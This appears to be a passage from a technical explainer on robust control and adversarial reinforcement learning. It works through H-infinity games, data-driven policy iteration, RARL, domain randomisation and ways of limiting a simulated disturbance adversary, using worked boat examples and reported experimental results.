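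*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) applies this idea to robots among changing obstacles. Ordinary training produces errors in both directions, so the network can mark a dangerous state safe when the obstacles are in a rare arrangement. The paper's method enlarges the set of states marked safe subject to the inequality, and searches for counterexamples to train on. It also caps the margin l, so that obstacles beyond a known distance cannot affect V and the network needs only a small window around the robot. Finding no counterexample proves safety only if the search covers every possible window, but there are far fewer windows than arrangements of a whole scene.

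## Can the game be solved from data, without a model?

Most of the solutions so far require the plant's equations. Control engineers use the term adaptive dynamic programming for methods that estimate the game's value from measured trajectories and use that estimate to improve both players' policies. The designer still chooses the cost and γ, so the data are needed only to learn how the plant moves.

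### Fitting the payoff by least squares

In 2007 Asma Al-Tamimi, Frank Lewis and Murad Abu-Khalaf applied Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to linear games in discrete time. A Q-function gives the total payoff if the players choose any inputs now and play optimally afterwards. For the boat, this is a quadratic function of x, u and w, so the program has to find six coefficients, for x², u², w², xu, xw and uw.

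All six coefficients start at zero. As the boat moves, the program records its position, both inputs and its next position. Each record gives a target, the payoff of that step plus the value of the next position under the latest fit. The program then fits the coefficients to the targets by least squares, and repeats.

Suppose γ² = 3 and the latest fit gives position x the value 1.6x². The boat is at 1, the engine moves it by −0.5 and the current by 0.2, so the next position is 0.7. The target is 1² + 0.5² − 3 × 0.2² + 1.6 × 0.7² = 1.914. The program measures the next position, so it can compute the target without the formula x + u + w. Six sufficiently different records determine the six coefficients.

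Successive fits value a position at x², 1.6x², 1.774x² and 1.813x². These are the numbers from the Riccati recursion, which normally starts at the end of the game and works backwards. The same researchers' *Adaptive critic designs for discrete-time zero-sum games* describes this kind of learning as solving the Riccati equation forward in time. The fits converge to

x² + u² − 3w² + 1.823(x + u + w)²

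Multiplied out, the coefficients are 2.823 for x² and u², −1.177 for w², and 3.646 for each product. To find the gains, arrange them in a symmetric matrix H, with half of each product's coefficient on either side of the diagonal. Setting the derivatives with respect to u and w to zero gives u = −Kx, with

K = (H_uu − H_uw H_ww⁻¹ H_wu)⁻¹ (H_ux − H_uw H_ww⁻¹ H_wx)

For the boat this is 4.646/5.646 = 0.823, and the matching formula for the disturbance player gives w = 0.274x. Both agree with the gains derived from the model. In larger plants the entries of H become matrix blocks, and the formula stays the same.

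### Policy iteration

In continuous time there is no next step to fit, and most methods use policy iteration, which alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation finds the payoff V that results if both players keep their current feedback laws. Improvement replaces those laws with the best ones for that V, u = −½gᵀ∇V and w = hᵀ∇V/(2γ²), as in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation.

If the continuous boat has gain K and the disturbance player uses w = Lx, the payoff is Px², where

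P = (1 + K² − 3L²)/(2(K − L))

The improvement step sets K = P and L = P/3. Starting from a gain of 2 and no disturbance, the successive values of P are 1.25, 1.225 and 1.2247449, the last of which is correct to seven decimal places. Convergence is fast because updating both players at once amounts to Newton's method for the Riccati equation.

The benefit is greater for nonlinear plants because the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation contains products of the slopes of V, whereas the evaluation equation is linear in V. If the designer writes V as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as polynomials, evaluation becomes a least-squares problem for the weights.

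Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Frank Lewis published a version for nonlinear games in 2012, called synchronous policy iteration. It finds the solution while the plant runs by continuously adjusting three neural networks, one for the value and one for each player's policy. The method still requires a full model of the plant.

Measurements can replace part of the model. If both players follow the laws under evaluation, the drop in V over any interval equals the payoff accumulated. A boat with a gain of 2 and no current moves from 1 metre to 0.368 metres in half a second, while the payoff grows by 1.081. Since V = Px² and x² falls by 0.865, P must be 1.081/0.865 = 1.25. But this method requires making the disturbance follow the disturbance player's law, which is impossible with real wind.

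### Data gathered under other policies

Off-policy learning removes this restriction. Luo, Wu and Huang (2013), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design*, start from a plant that moves under arbitrary inputs u and w, and correct for the difference between these and the laws u′ and w′ that they want to evaluate. Over any interval,

V(end) − V(start) = −∫(q + |u′|² − γ²|w′|²) dt + ∫∇Vᵀg(u − u′) dt + ∫∇Vᵀh(w − w′) dt

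The function f, which describes how the plant moves by itself, does not appear, but in this version the designer must still know g and h, which describe how the inputs act on the plant.

If the boat sits still for one second at one metre, with the engine off and no current, the data from that second are enough to evaluate a controller with a gain of 2, even though that controller never ran. Substituting V = Px² into the formula gives 0 = −5 + 4P, because V does not change, so P is 1.25. The same data also give the next two values of P, 1.225 and 1.2247449, so no new data are needed.

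Luo and his co-authors tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft with three state variables: angle of attack, pitch rate and elevator deflection. The control is the voltage to the elevator's actuator, and the disturbance is wind gusts. They set γ = 5 and recorded 100 samples of 0.1 seconds each, or ten seconds of flight, with random noise as the inputs. The value function's six weights started at zero and, by the fifth iteration, matched the solution that the Riccati equation gives when the model is known.

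This is a favourable case. The plant is linear, so six quadratic terms can represent V exactly. The eigenvalues of the published model also show that the plant is stable without control, so starting from zero is safe.

The second test used a nonlinear benchmark, a cart on a spring that carries a rotating weight. With 300 samples and 20 polynomial terms, the coefficients settled after three iterations. Under one decaying disturbance, the measured ratio of output size to disturbance size was 3.70, well below the chosen γ of 6. γ is supposed to bound the ratio for every disturbance, so this one test can't confirm the bound, although a ratio above 6 would have refuted it.

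The published weights also give some states a negative value. When the angle a of the physical weight is the only nonzero state variable, the learned value is −0.46a². The true value cannot be negative, because the disturbance player can always do nothing. The dissipation inequality also guarantees the bound only if V is never negative. So although the learned weights had stopped changing, they did not give a correct value function.

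### What the data must contain

If the designer doesn't know g and h either, the new gains become unknowns in the regression. For the boat, the second in which it stays still then gives 0 = −5 + 4K, so the controller's new gain K is still 1.25. That second gives no information about L, because there was no current. If a current of one metre per second then pushes the boat outwards for another second while the engine holds it in place, the equation is 0 = −5 + 2K + 6L, so L is 0.417.

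If nobody had measured that current, the program would have recorded w = 0, and the second equation would have been 0 = −5 + 2K. The equations for the two seconds would then give gains of 1.25 and 2.5. Off-policy methods therefore need a record of the disturbance, even though they don't need to control it. The engineer cannot calculate the current from the boat's motion without a model that predicts how the boat would have moved in still water.

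For discrete time, *H∞ Optimal Control of Unknown Linear Discrete-Time Systems* likewise reuses data from one fixed policy and doesn't require the disturbance to follow a prescribed law. A designer can also inject an artificial disturbance through a spare actuator or in a simulator. This is easy in a simulator, and deep adversarial training relies on simulators, but someone has to build them from a model first.

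The inputs also have to vary independently of the state. If the inputs to the boat that moves in steps are always u = −0.823x and w = 0.274x, all six terms in its Q-function are proportional to x², and the data determine only one combination of the six coefficients. Engineers therefore add probing noise to both inputs.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the size of the plant. A linear plant with ten state variables, one control and one disturbance has a Q-function with 78 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least 78 transitions. Twelve transitions are enough to fit the plant's matrices, because each one gives an equation for every state variable. For a plant known to be linear, fitting a model and then solving the Riccati equation is hard to improve on. Skipping the model makes more sense for nonlinear plants whose equations nobody can write in a convenient form.

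Wu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns in linear continuous-time games. Ordinary off-policy methods estimate the value matrix and both players' gains together. With 50 state variables, one control and one disturbance, the matrix has 1,275 unknown entries and the gains only 100. Their method combines measurement intervals so that the changes in the state's squares and products add up to zero, which cancels the value matrix. The two seconds of boat data already have this property, since the boat ended each second where it began. These data therefore determine both gains but not the value matrix.

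Wu and colleagues prove that the data can determine the best policies even when the data do not determine the value matrix. They also report that their method needs much less computation and memory. It may not need less data, though. If the state varies freely, the method still needs as many intervals as there were unknowns originally, because cancelling the value matrix uses up 1,275 intervals.

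### Choosing a start and a level

Policy iteration usually has to start from feedback laws that keep the plant stable. Suppose an engineer gets a sign wrong and starts the continuous boat with K = −0.5 and no disturbance. P is then −1.25, and the iteration converges to −1.2247, the negative root of the Riccati equation. The corresponding feedback law steers the boat away from its mooring. With off-policy data the boat never has to follow this law during learning, so the only sign of the error is that P is negative, which is impossible for the cost it represents.

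For the boat, any positive gain is a safe start. For an unstable plant with unknown dynamics, finding a safe start can be a large part of the original problem. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method converges only from a good enough initial guess, and that choosing that guess depends on experience. Wu and colleagues assume the designer already has a stabilising start. Li and colleagues start from zero on the same F-16 model, but this is weak evidence that starting from zero would work on an unstable plant, and their method uses the plant's equations.

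The designer also has to choose the attenuation level γ without knowing which values are feasible. In *H∞ Tracking Control via Variable Gain Gradient Descent-Based Integral Reinforcement Learning*, Mishra and Ghosh (2020) train a controller to follow a moving target without using any of the plant's equations, but they choose γ by trial and error and assume that a working initial policy is already known.

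In the boat example, a bad choice of γ shows up in the computed numbers. In discrete time with γ² = 1.9, the fourth fit gives w² a positive coefficient, +0.035, so the payoff has no upper limit. In continuous time with γ² = 0.5, policy iteration gives 1.25, 0.225, −2.11, −0.82, 0.20 and so on, and never converges. On a larger plant, an engineer who sees such numbers may not know whether γ, the starting policy or the data caused the problem. With off-policy data, the engineer can reuse the same measurements to try another γ, because they do not depend on γ.

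### Errors in each iteration

Real data contain errors, so each evaluation is slightly wrong. If every evaluation of the continuous boat were 1 percent too high, P would settle at 1.237 instead of 1.225. The errors don't accumulate, because each Newton step corrects most of the error in the previous value.

*Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem with unknown dynamics* (Sun and Jia, 2024) proves a result of this kind for linear plants with noise whose strength depends on the state and the control. If the error in each iteration is small enough, the method ends close to the saddle point. It doesn't need the plant's matrices and collects data only once. However, the regression uses expected values, which an engineer can only estimate by averaging noisy measurements.

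Their method uses two loops. The inner loop finds the best controller against a fixed disturbance law, and the outer loop updates that law. For the continuous boat, successive passes of the outer loop give P = 1, 1.215 and 1.2247. The first value is that of the ordinary regulator and the values rise from there, so stopping early gives a less cautious controller than intended.

Sun and Jia confirmed convergence in simulations of a plant with two state variables and a system with four, made of two masses connected by springs. *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) continues work on noisy linear games. In practice, the errors may not be small enough for such theorems to apply.

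### Tests on harder plants

In *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, Wallace and Si tested four leading methods, including the single-controller version of synchronous policy iteration. They left out games to diagnose the simpler problem first. Methods for games use many of the same techniques and add a second player's gains, so there is little reason to expect games to be easier.

The first plant had two state variables and a known exact solution. The methods mostly worked when the designers' chosen functions could represent this solution exactly, but the regressions were fragile. A condition number measures how much a regression can magnify errors in its data. For integral reinforcement learning, which evaluates policies from measured payoffs as in the half-second boat example, the condition number averaged about 10⁵. Adding one unnecessary function raised it to 5.6 × 10⁵. With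 seven plausible functions that omitted a term of the true solution, it reached 5.8 × 10¹¹, and the weights oscillated, then diverged.

Synchronous policy iteration avoids this regression, but Wallace and Si could not get its published rule for adjusting the controller to work. The stability proof doesn't cover the variant they used instead, which came from the inventors' code. With the seven functions, probing noise of amplitude above about 3.5 eventually made the plant unstable, and learning stalled when the noise was weaker.

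The last test was a pole balanced on a moving cart, a standard benchmark with four state variables. Wallace and Si used the model to design a stabilising initial controller, but none of the four methods succeeded. One lost stability after two iterations, one stopped learning, one had diverging weights, and one never produced a stabilising controller.

These results suggest that the F-16 test was a favorable case, because the plant was stable and the chosen functions could represent the answer exactly. They don't contradict the convergence theorems, which typically guarantee a good approximation given "sufficiently many" functions. Wallace and Si found that the regressions failed before they could include that many.

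Wallace and Si have since proposed methods of their own. *A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees* (2024) excites the plant by changing the target that the controller follows. This method relies on known physical dynamics, so its better behaviour comes partly from reintroducing some of the model. *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control* (2025) reports guarantees of convergence and stability, and good results on three plants, including an unstable hypersonic vehicle.

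## How did reinforcement learning take over the disturbance player?

Adaptive dynamic programming grew out of control engineering, and its users could check their results against a Riccati equation. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the same game because their agents learned in simulators, where they could practice easily, and often failed on plants that differed from the simulated one.

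### Actor, disturber and critic

Morimoto and Doya applied H-infinity theory to this problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), and a journal version followed in 2005. Like control engineers, they treated a model's error as a disturbance that may not behave like random noise.

Their agent maximises reward, so the price on the disturbance appears as a bonus: the agent receives its ordinary reward plus γ²w² for withstanding the disturbance w. The method learns three functions. The critic estimates the value of each state, the actor chooses the control u, and the disturber chooses w. The actor and the disturber each add a little random noise n to their choices. The critic then compares the outcome with its prediction, and the difference δ is positive if things went better than expected. Each parameter v of the two policies changes by

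actor: ηδn × ∂u/∂v

disturber: −ηδn × ∂w/∂v

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the boat is two metres out, the actor uses u = −Kx, and a noise of −0.1 makes the engine pull slightly harder than the policy asks. If the outcome beats the prediction by 0.5 and η is 0.1, K rises by 0.01. The disturber's rule has the opposite sign, so it learns to repeat whatever made the outcome worse.

Morimoto and Doya first tested the method on a pendulum near its upright position, where the motion is almost linear. With γ = 2, the critic converged to the solution of the Riccati equation, and the two policies came close to the matching feedback laws. Learning started from a controller that already stabilised the pendulum. The payoff also discounts later rewards, which weakens the guarantee because the bound applies to discounted energies, and these can be finite even for an error that keeps growing, if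 it grows slowly enough.

In the second test, the agent had to swing a hanging pendulum up and balance it. The penalty per unit of squared input was only 21 percent higher for the disturber than for the actor, so the disturber was a strong opponent. After 1,000 trials with a 1 kg pendulum, the agent could also swing up one that weighed 3 kg and had 30 times the friction. An ordinary agent failed on the heavier pendulum, though it needed fewer swings on the original one.

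When the plant's equations are known, the gradient of the value function determines both the control input and the disturbance, so the actor and the disturber need not be learned separately. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* uses this shortcut and derives the worst disturbance for errors in the state, action, observation and model.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

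In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues combined the game with deep neural networks. Their method, RARL, assumes, following Başar and Bernhard, that errors in a model act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than the simulated one resembles a force on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A designer could instead train on many combinations of the properties that might be wrong, but Pinto and colleagues consider it infeasible to list them all. They hypothesise that an agent that withstands all disturbances will also cope with a changed mass or a new floor.

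The protagonist, the agent that learns the task, plays a zero-sum Markov game against an adversary that chooses the forces. Solving for the equilibrium directly takes an effort that grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces, so RARL alternates:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, simulate a batch of attempts at the task, and use them to improve the protagonist. Repeat this a set number of times.
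3. Hold the protagonist fixed and improve the adversary in the same way, on fresh attempts.
4. Go back to step 2.

The adversary keeps learning because the protagonist could otherwise specialise in resisting one pattern of forces. Training the two players in turn can be unstable, however, even in linear-quadratic games. Both players learn by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training took 100 rounds on the simplest task and 500 on the others.

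RARL keeps the two-player game from H-infinity control but does not penalize the adversary for the force it uses. Instead, the designer caps that force. The method therefore has no attenuation level, and it gives no bound for the trained policy on the harm per unit of disturbance energy.

Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and chose the places where the adversary could push. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. The table gives the scores of the best policies when no adversary acts, with standard deviations. The baseline is TRPO trained without an adversary.

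| Task | Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Three links in a thick fluid | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | One leg | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D | Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

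RARL's best policy was ahead by 7 percent on HalfCheetah and 8 percent on Walker2D, but about 1 percent behind on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL's average over all 50 policies was ahead on each of these four tasks.

The gains are surprising, because the regulator is the best controller for the boat when no opponent acts. Likewise, if training always found the best policy, no agent could outperform one trained without an adversary when both were tested without one. The baseline must therefore have fallen short of the best policy on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Pinto and colleagues mention that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on Walker2D end in a stable walk. The adversary may have helped by pushing the robot into states it would otherwise rarely have visited.

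In the main tests, the researchers took trained policies and varied the mass of the pendulum, or of the torso on the three robots with legs, and the friction of the floor. RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the baseline's, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they also did better under most combinations of mass and friction. None of the agents in these tests was trained with random forces or random masses, so the tests could not show whether the forces had to come from a learned opponent.

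The adversary learned sensible tactics. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay underneath. A push the other way would have let the cart recover by slowing down.

### Can a force stand in for an error in the model?

Newton's second law gives the premise some support. A motor that pushes a cart of mass m with force F accelerates it by F/m. If the cart is twice as heavy as the model assumes, the acceleration is

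F/(2m) = (F − F/2)/m

The heavy cart therefore moves exactly like the modelled cart with an opposing force of F/2. To imitate this error, the adversary has to push on the cart itself, reach half the motor's force, and vary its push with the motor's command from moment to moment. If the designer lets it push only on the pole, or caps its force too low, training may never include anything like a heavy cart.

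In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested the premise by training agents against forces and then changing the masses. They compared several methods on a single pendulum, with 20 training runs each. The table shows the average cost, so lower is better. The last column gives the worst result over 15 combinations of pole and cart mass. Their own method, CoDRA, restrains the adversary by rewarding it for the ratio of cost to squared force.

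| Training | Nothing changed | Constant push of 6 units | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

When the masses changed, RARL's worst cost was slightly higher than that of an agent trained without disturbances, and training on random forces doubled the cost. Training on random masses worked best for changed masses, partly because its range included all the test masses, but it was the worst of these methods against a push. So on this task, practice with one kind of disturbance did not carry over to the other. One possible reason is that the motor could push with up to 300 units of force and the adversary with only 2.5. Even an adversary that pushed on the cart could have imitated a doubled cart mass only while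 the motor used less than 5 units.

The premise held up better on a double pendulum, which is much harder to balance. Training with random forces gave lower costs than RARL or training with random masses in eight of nine mass combinations, although the agent had never trained with changed masses. CoDRA's costs were lower still in the same eight, but its average over all nine was not statistically distinguishable from that of random forces. Training with forces can evidently prepare an agent for wrong masses, but the designer cannot count on it without testing.

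### An adversary that picks the transition probabilities

A robust Markov decision process describes errors in the model directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, start from an ordinary decision process and replace its transition probabilities with an ambiguity set, which contains every set of probabilities the designer considers plausible. The robust value of a policy is the lowest expected reward that any member P of this set produces:

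V(s) = min over P of E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …]

The agent looks for the policy with the highest robust value, as if nature picked P to hurt it.

Most methods assume that the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose independently in each state. Suppose a boat travels 6 kilometres along a channel and back at 4 kilometres per hour relative to the water, and a current of 2 kilometres per hour flows all day in an unknown direction. The leg with the current takes one hour and the leg against it takes three, so the round trip takes four hours whichever way the current flows. Under the rectangular assumption, the adversary can reverse the current when the boat turns around, so each leg takes three hours and the worst-case round trip takes six.

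This pessimism makes the problem tractable, because dynamic programming can find the worst case one state at a time when the choices are independent. Without rectangularity, even evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. RARL's adversary has the same freedom because it picks a new force at every step, whereas a robot that is heavier than its model stays heavier throughout.

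Li, Hu and their co-authors build their ambiguity set from a finite number of simulators, such as models of a drone in different winds. In each state, nature chooses the probability that each simulator determines the next step, and the controller chooses its action without seeing nature's choice. Their algorithm comes within ε of the best robust value, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

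Earlier methods with such guarantees for continuous states had to restrict the ambiguity set. One required that no outcome be more than 1/β times as likely as in a reference model, which allows an increase of only 1 percent when β = 0.99. The new algorithm does not need this limit, but it assumes a finite number of actions, while a robot's motors can take a continuous range of commands. Its accuracy also depends on how well the chosen functions can approximate the value function.

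### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new properties at the start of each run, with no need for an adversary to choose them. The agent learns to do well on average across these draws. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual version in 2017. They trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

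Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics instead. Their robot arm learned in simulation to push an object to a target, then did so reliably in the real world without further training.

A policy with a high average score can still fail on some robots. Suppose one policy scores 100 on nine robots out of ten and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 80 on all of them. The first is better under domain randomisation, which uses the average score (90 against 80), but the second is better in a game against the worst robot (80 against 0).

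A policy with memory can learn a property that stays fixed during a run. For example, if the controller orders the boat to move two metres in still water and it moves only one, the engine has half its expected strength, and the policy can double its next command. It can learn much less from an adversary that changes its force at every step.

The designer still has to choose which properties to vary and how widely. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, counted between 31 and 67 settings for each of three tasks on a physical robot arm: reaching, pushing and sliding. They also tried a simpler method, with only 7 to 13 settings, that leaves the simulator's properties alone and applies random forces at every step. When they allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after training, random forces worked at least as well as domain randomisation. Policies with a memory did no better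 than simple ones. These results support RARL's premise better than most simulations do, because the errors came from a real robot, but the forces that stood in for those errors were random rather than learned by an opponent.

Neither kind of variation makes up for a model that is badly wrong. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* describes a four-legged robot whose policy did not transfer from simulation to the real robot until researchers improved the model of its motors and randomised only what remained uncertain. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) falls between the two kinds of variation by learning which simulator settings to practise on. It does not use a zero-sum game because such games make training less stable.

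### Recent adversarial methods

Researchers now working on RARL mostly try to make training more stable. In one common test, they freeze the trained protagonist, train a new adversary against it, and record the protagonist's score.

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single critic with several, because their average varies less than one critic's estimates, which can swing widely when the adversary changes its behaviour. The agent values each action at the average estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple falls from 1 to nearly 0 during training. If three critics estimate an action's value at 10, 12 and 14, the agent uses 14 at the start and about 12 at the end. The agent therefore begins by trying actions whose value is uncertain.

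*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, introduces RACER, which weakens the adversary's incentive to attack when the robot is already close to falling. RACER also has two critics and penalises differences between their estimates. The agent uses the lower estimate, so a large difference would make it too pessimistic.

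The table shows average scores against a fresh adversary over five training runs. Both newer methods build on QARL (2024), which makes the adversary gradually more rational during training.

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 | 254 | 342 | 300 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 | 293 | 313 | 310 |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 | 111 | 335 | not tested |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 | 9 | 97 | not tested |
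| Hopper-Stand | 153 | 145 | not tested | 190 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 | 498.3 | not tested | 498.5 |

UACER leads by a wide margin on three of its four tasks. It also scored higher than RACER on both tasks they share, though the 2026 paper does not compare the two. RACER's lead over the methods it was compared with is less secure, because its scores on Hopper-Stand have a standard deviation of 191, as large as their average, and there was almost no room for improvement on Cartpole-Balance.

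The tests of RACER's penalty on disagreement also look noisy. Compared with no penalty, a weight of 0.0001 improved the results on all four tasks, 0.001 worsened them on all four, and 0.01 improved them on all four. No obvious mechanism would produce this pattern, and with five runs per setting, chance is a likely explanation.

### Broader benchmarks and physical robots

Researchers who propose a method usually choose their own tests. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms through the same 220 task changes, such as different friction, noisy sensors and late commands. Scores run from 0 to 100 between two reference results for each task. The robust methods had their smallest lead, 5.1 points, under the most severe changes, where a designer would most need robustness. Under the mildest changes, they led by 10.3 points.

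RARL is designed to handle changes in the physics, but a version of domain randomisation performed best in that category. That version varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by no more than 10 percent during training. The comparison is not quite even, because the two methods used different underlying learning algorithms.

In a test of the benchmark's strongest methods on Hopper, delayed commands alone cut the score by about two-thirds, much as a late sensor upset the boat with a gain of 1. When several changes were combined, these methods fell below half of their normal scores, including one that had trained against an adversary that corrupts its observations.

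Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It kept 95 percent of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 percent when the image was blurred. Training against an adversary that pushes on the robot would not have prepared the model for blur.

Researchers also use adversaries to test finished controllers, as *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) does for four-legged robots that learned to walk. *Turning Safety into Competence* puts a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, in a game against a person. The attacker has to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender tries to stop it, often at close contact. The researchers ran their game-trained policy and four alternatives for ten rounds in each role. They conclude that their policy copes better with opponents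 unlike those it met in training. All five policies had also trained with domain randomisation, so the game supplemented randomised physics rather than replacing it.

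## How is the adversary's strength set?

An adversary without limits could defeat any controller, so every version of the game limits it. H-infinity control penalizes the disturbance player for the energy it uses, while RARL caps its force. Later methods use other limits, and the choice affects which disturbances an agent learns to withstand.

| Budget | What the designer sets | What the adversary can do |
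|---|---|---|
| Price on energy | γ² per unit | Push as hard as the harm justifies |
| Cap on total energy | Largest sum of w² | Save its energy for one hard push |
| Cap at each step | Largest size of w | Push at full strength all the time |
| Share of the action | A probability or weight α | Replace or dilute the agent's commands |
| Penalty for unusual behaviour | A reference distribution and a temperature τ | Do harm mainly in plausible ways |

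An adversary penalized for its pushes behaves very differently near the mooring from one whose pushes are only capped at each step. With a penalty weight of γ² = 3, the adversary's best push is 0.274x, which shrinks to zero as the boat approaches the mooring. With a cap of one metre per step and no penalty, it pushes a full metre even when the boat is at the mooring.

### From a price to a cap

An engineer is more likely to know how strong a disturbance can be than how heavily to penalize it, but the game with a penalty is easier to solve than the game with a limit. Lee and colleagues therefore use the penalty game to solve the limit game. Their plant is subject to random noise and to an adversary whose average squared disturbance may not exceed ε. They solve the penalty game for a trial value of the penalty γ, compute the adversary's average squared disturbance, and adjust γ until that average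 equals ε.

For the boat that moves in steps, suppose the noise has variance one and ε = 1. At γ = 2, the adversary's average squared push is 0.76, which is below 1, so the penalty is too high. The push is 2.67 at γ = 1.75 and 1.31 at γ = 1.875, so both of those penalties are too low. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to γ = 1.93, or γ² = 3.74, and a gain of 0.771.

F is the enlarged weight on future error in the one-step game. A controller designed for the penalty γ² keeps the average cost per step below F plus γ² times the average squared push. The cap limits the average squared push to ε, so this bound is at most F + γ²ε. For ε = 1, it is 7.65 at γ² = 3, 7.10 at γ² = 3.74 and 7.63 at γ² = 5. The controller should use the penalty that gives the lowest bound. Strong duality, which holds when a quadratic function is maximised under a single quadratic limit, means that the adversary can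 reach that lowest bound, so solving the game with a penalty instead of a cap does not increase the controller's worst-case cost. Noise complicates the proof because the right penalty could differ from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the averages settle over a long run, so one penalty is enough.

Unlike the regulator's gain, the gain under a cap depends on the strength of the noise. At a fixed γ, the adversary's average squared push is proportional to the noise variance. If that variance falls to a third while the cap stays at 1, γ² has to fall to about 3, and the gain rises to 0.823.

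The same approach works without noise. In *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings reduce the problem with a cap on total energy to a search for one number, the penalty on the disturbance's energy. In tests on random plants with 15 to 65 state variables, the search took only 40 to 50 evaluations.

### When the adversary has to randomise

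The disturbance player has a single best push under any feasible penalty, but may have two if the push is capped instead. Suppose the boat has one step left, the current can move it by at most one metre, and the controller minimises u² + (x + u + w)². This expression curves upwards in w, so the worst push is always a full metre left or right.

If the boat starts half a metre to the right of its mooring, a controller that commits first does best with u = −0.5. Pushes in either direction are then equally harmful, and the cost is 1.25. If the current always pushed right, the controller could use u = −0.75 and reduce the cost to 1.125. If it always pushed left, the controller could reduce the cost even further. The disturbance player can guarantee an expected cost of 1.25 only by randomising, pushing right with probability 3/4 and left with probability 1/4.

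If the boat starts more than one metre out, pushing it farther away is clearly worse for the controller, and a fixed push is part of a saddle point. Mannini and colleagues find the same division between near and far starts in a two-step game on the boat with one unit of total energy. The result depends on who commits first when the boat starts at the mooring or within √3 metres of it, but not when it starts farther out.

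The controller needs no randomness in this example, so its guarantee is unaffected. The difficulty arises when a designer trains the adversary as a deterministic neural network, which cannot choose at random to push to the right with probability 3/4.

### A share of the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's commands. In their first formulation, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In their second, the plant always receives the blend

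(1 − α)a + αā

where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. They compare replacement to a sudden push, and blending to a steady force such as the effect of extra weight.

In the earlier heavy-cart example, when the motor is at full throttle and an adversary with α = 0.1 pushes the other way, the motor keeps 80 percent of its force, as if the cart were 25 percent heavier. The adversary needs α = 0.25 to imitate a cart of twice the mass. Because it acts through the motor, its strength automatically scales with the motor's, unlike the strength of RARL's separate force on the pole. But it cannot imitate a push on a part that the motor does not move directly.

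Tessler and colleagues prove that replacement always has an optimal deterministic policy, while blending may not. Suppose a car must swerve left or right around an obstacle, and α is one half. If the car always swerves left, a blending adversary steers right, and the car goes straight into the obstacle. If the car picks a side at random, the adversary can cancel the swerve only half the time. Under replacement, the adversary steers into the obstacle whenever it has control, so the car gains nothing by randomising. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless use deterministic networks for both formulations in their experiments, so training with blending can miss the best policy.

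The experiments on the Hopper robot used values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and tested the agents with masses not used in training. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while blending showed no clear pattern across values of α. With α = 0.1, both formulations beat ordinary training on most other tasks, often even without any disturbance.

The inverted pendulum was an exception, because replacement did worse there than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. Lee and Lee later had similar trouble on their version of this task. With α = 0.1 and nothing changed in the test, the average cost was 4.24 for replacement and 8.17 for blending, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training.

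### Limits on how fast a push may change

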